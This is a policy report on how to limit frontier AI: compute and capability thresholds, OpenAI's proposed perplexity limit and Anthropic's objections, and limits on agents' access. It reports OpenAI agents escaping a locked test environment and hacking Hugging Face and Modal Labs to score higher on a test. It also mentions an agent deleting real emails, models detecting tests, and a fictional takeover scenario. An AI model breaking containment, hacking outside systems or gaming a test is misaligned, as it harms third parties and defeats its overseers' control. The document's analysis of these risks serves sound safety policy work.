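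McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this to score higher on a hacking test. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident.

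Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. That would cover more models, but better algorithms would gradually make it less effective too. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset a little over three years of progress.

### Thresholds based on tests

Developers base their own safety frameworks on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

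This tracks danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it doesn't measure intelligence alone, because the test assumes that the model has tools. It also depends on good tests. In May 2025, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out. Such judgements are even harder when models recognise that they are being tested.

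### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits.

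The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads "Please pay the" and the next three tokens are "invoice", "by" and "Friday". If the model gave these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as it came to each one, its perplexity on them is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}\right)^{1/3}=\left(2\times 4\times 8\right)^{1/3}=4.$$

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

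On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small differences in loss compound with each token. If the models split text into the same tokens, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the actual text ten times more probable for every ten tokens.

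Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, justifies the use of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to computation for that reason.

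### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

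OpenAI's own models show how much this leaves out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the OpenAI models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
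| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily cheat. It could alter its training to worsen the loss without making the model itself worse, according to a Chinese report on the essay, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

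In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, even if labs kept to it honestly. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because labs would shift effort from pretraining to the later stages. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Still, halving the speed would give safety researchers a good deal of extra time.

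A common limit also requires labs to measure loss on the same scale. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that loss depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. A shared test set could solve this if no lab trained on it.

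O'Shei's other objection is that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that lets software use an outside service. This would hold even if the scale were perfect. The office assistant's model has the same perplexity whether or not the assistant can make payments. In this report's terms, a perplexity limit restricts one part of reasoning depth but not context breadth or action scope.

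Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. Faisal reports that this approach would fit with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for labs to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Amodei's rule would restrict what a model may be used for, however intelligent it is.

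### Official texts on access

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The first of the report's ten principles is "least privilege". The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", so it is not binding.

The Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is more specific. It advises organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront". They should consider which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can only read or also write, and whether its actions can be undone. The framework therefore treats reading and acting as separate sources of risk, but compliance is again voluntary.

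The EU combines both approaches. The safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess a model's capabilities and tendencies, as well as affordances such as "access to tools" and the level of human oversight. The code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act, and this chapter covers only models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can put a model in that class even if it is below the Act's computation threshold, and one criterion is "the tools it has access to". But the duties fall on the model's developer, which can assess typical tools in advance but can't know that a particular customer will connect the model to both its payroll and its incoming mail.

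### Is power or intelligence the thing to control?

The most developed argument for concentrating on access comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people need to control an AI system's power, not its intelligence. They think AI could become far more capable without becoming uncontrollable, because people decide what to connect it to. A system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

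They also doubt that a model can be made safe on its own. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, and better reasoning wouldn't help, because the request doesn't contain that information. The recipient's mail system is better placed to stop the fraud because it can check where the message came from and how many copies went out.

Experience with agents gives some reason to doubt the claim about gradual trust. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had earned trust on a test inbox before it deleted emails from the real one, and people who tire of permission requests tend to approve them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can withhold power from agents, but they may not do so.

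In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the distinction between limiting intelligence and limiting access, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would obtain power whether or not anyone granted it. In their fictional scenario, an AI called Sable spreads copies of itself, acquires money and gets people to act for it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI would actually gain power. They compare the situation to a game against a much stronger chess program, where a spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves. They therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

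The chess comparison assumes that the stronger player has enough legal moves available. An agent that can't guess a random key has to find a flaw in the software, a copy of the key or a person who will help, and owners can make each of these rarer. Safety depends on whether owners close these routes faster than better models find them. Suppose a model escapes its test environment in one run out of a million. Over 100,000 runs, there is about a 10% chance of at least one escape. If a better model escapes the same environment in one run out of 10,000, at least one escape in 100,000 runs is almost certain.

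The Hugging Face incident is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. OpenAI had withheld internet access from its agents, but they obtained it anyway by reasoning and hacking. However, entering some companies' systems is far from gaining lasting power, and OpenAI could respond by rebuilding its containment. The incident shows that capable agents can break through a limit on access, but not that every such limit will fail.

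In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing rapidly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so determine how fast it affects the world. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Neither side now relies on progress stalling, so the disagreement has narrowed mainly to whether institutions can keep control of power when highly capable systems seek it. Resilience also helps if institutions sometimes fail, because a company that can restore its data and replace stolen credentials loses less when an agent gets in.

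### Checking that people follow the rules

Limits on models are easier to supervise in one respect, since only a few companies build the most capable ones and an authority could place auditors in all of them. Deciding what the auditors should measure is harder. Computation is easy to count but increasingly misleading, and measuring ability, which is more relevant, takes elaborate tests.

Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large groups of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls McCandlish's disclosure very bad news for such plans, because dangerous models might soon need less computation than anyone monitors. A reply to the post points out that the disclosure covered most, but not all, Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may well have used more computation.

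Limits on access are easier to check than limits on intelligence, but harder to enforce. An auditor can tell within minutes from an agent's list of permissions whether it can make payments, without judging how intelligent it is. But a huge number of businesses run agents, and any of them can change the permissions the day after an inspection. Regulators could check a sample of businesses or examine records after an incident, as they do with many other workplace rules.

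### When anyone can download the model

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back or see how people use them. Developers therefore have to apply any limit on the model before release. The limit also has to cover developers who release weights. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so if only closed developers followed the limit, it might delay dangerous abilities by less than a year. Even a model that met a perplexity limit on release could become more capable later, because anyone with the weights could train it further with better reinforcement learning.

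An owner's restrictions on its own agent do not apply to someone else's copy. A thief who downloads a model will give it every tool available, but restrictions on the systems the thief wants to enter still apply. A bank that requires a valid credential and a second person's approval will require them from any agent, whoever runs it and whatever its weights. Access rules therefore still protect against downloaded models, provided they apply to the bank as well as to the people who run agents.

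### Costs and commercial pressure

People disagree about which developers a computation threshold would burden most. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put this figure at about one-hundredth of the computation used for leading models. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and many of its models currently fall below the 10^26 threshold. Both could be right. Lawmakers can address much of Sacks's objection by adding a test of company size, as California did when it reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual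 revenue.

Restricting access burdens the businesses that use agents with refused tasks and delays. Task-by-task permissions, such as those Noyan tested, would be harder for a small firm without a security team to run than for a bank.

Commercial pressure works against limits on both intelligence and access. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A handful of labs could in principle remove that pressure by agreeing on a limit. But such an agreement would do little about the pressure for wider access, which comes from millions of customers. An office assistant that can read the whole mailbox and the shared drive is more useful than one that sees a single folder, so the software company that offers wider access tends to win the contract.

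A company that owns an agent doesn't bear all the risk of giving it wide access. Suppose wide access saves the company €10,000 a year in staff time, but adds €4,000 a year to its own expected losses from hijacking and €12,000 to those of the customers and suppliers whose data the agent can read. The company will choose wide access because it gains €6,000 a year, although everyone together loses €6,000. If the law made the company pay for all the losses, narrower access would be cheaper for it.
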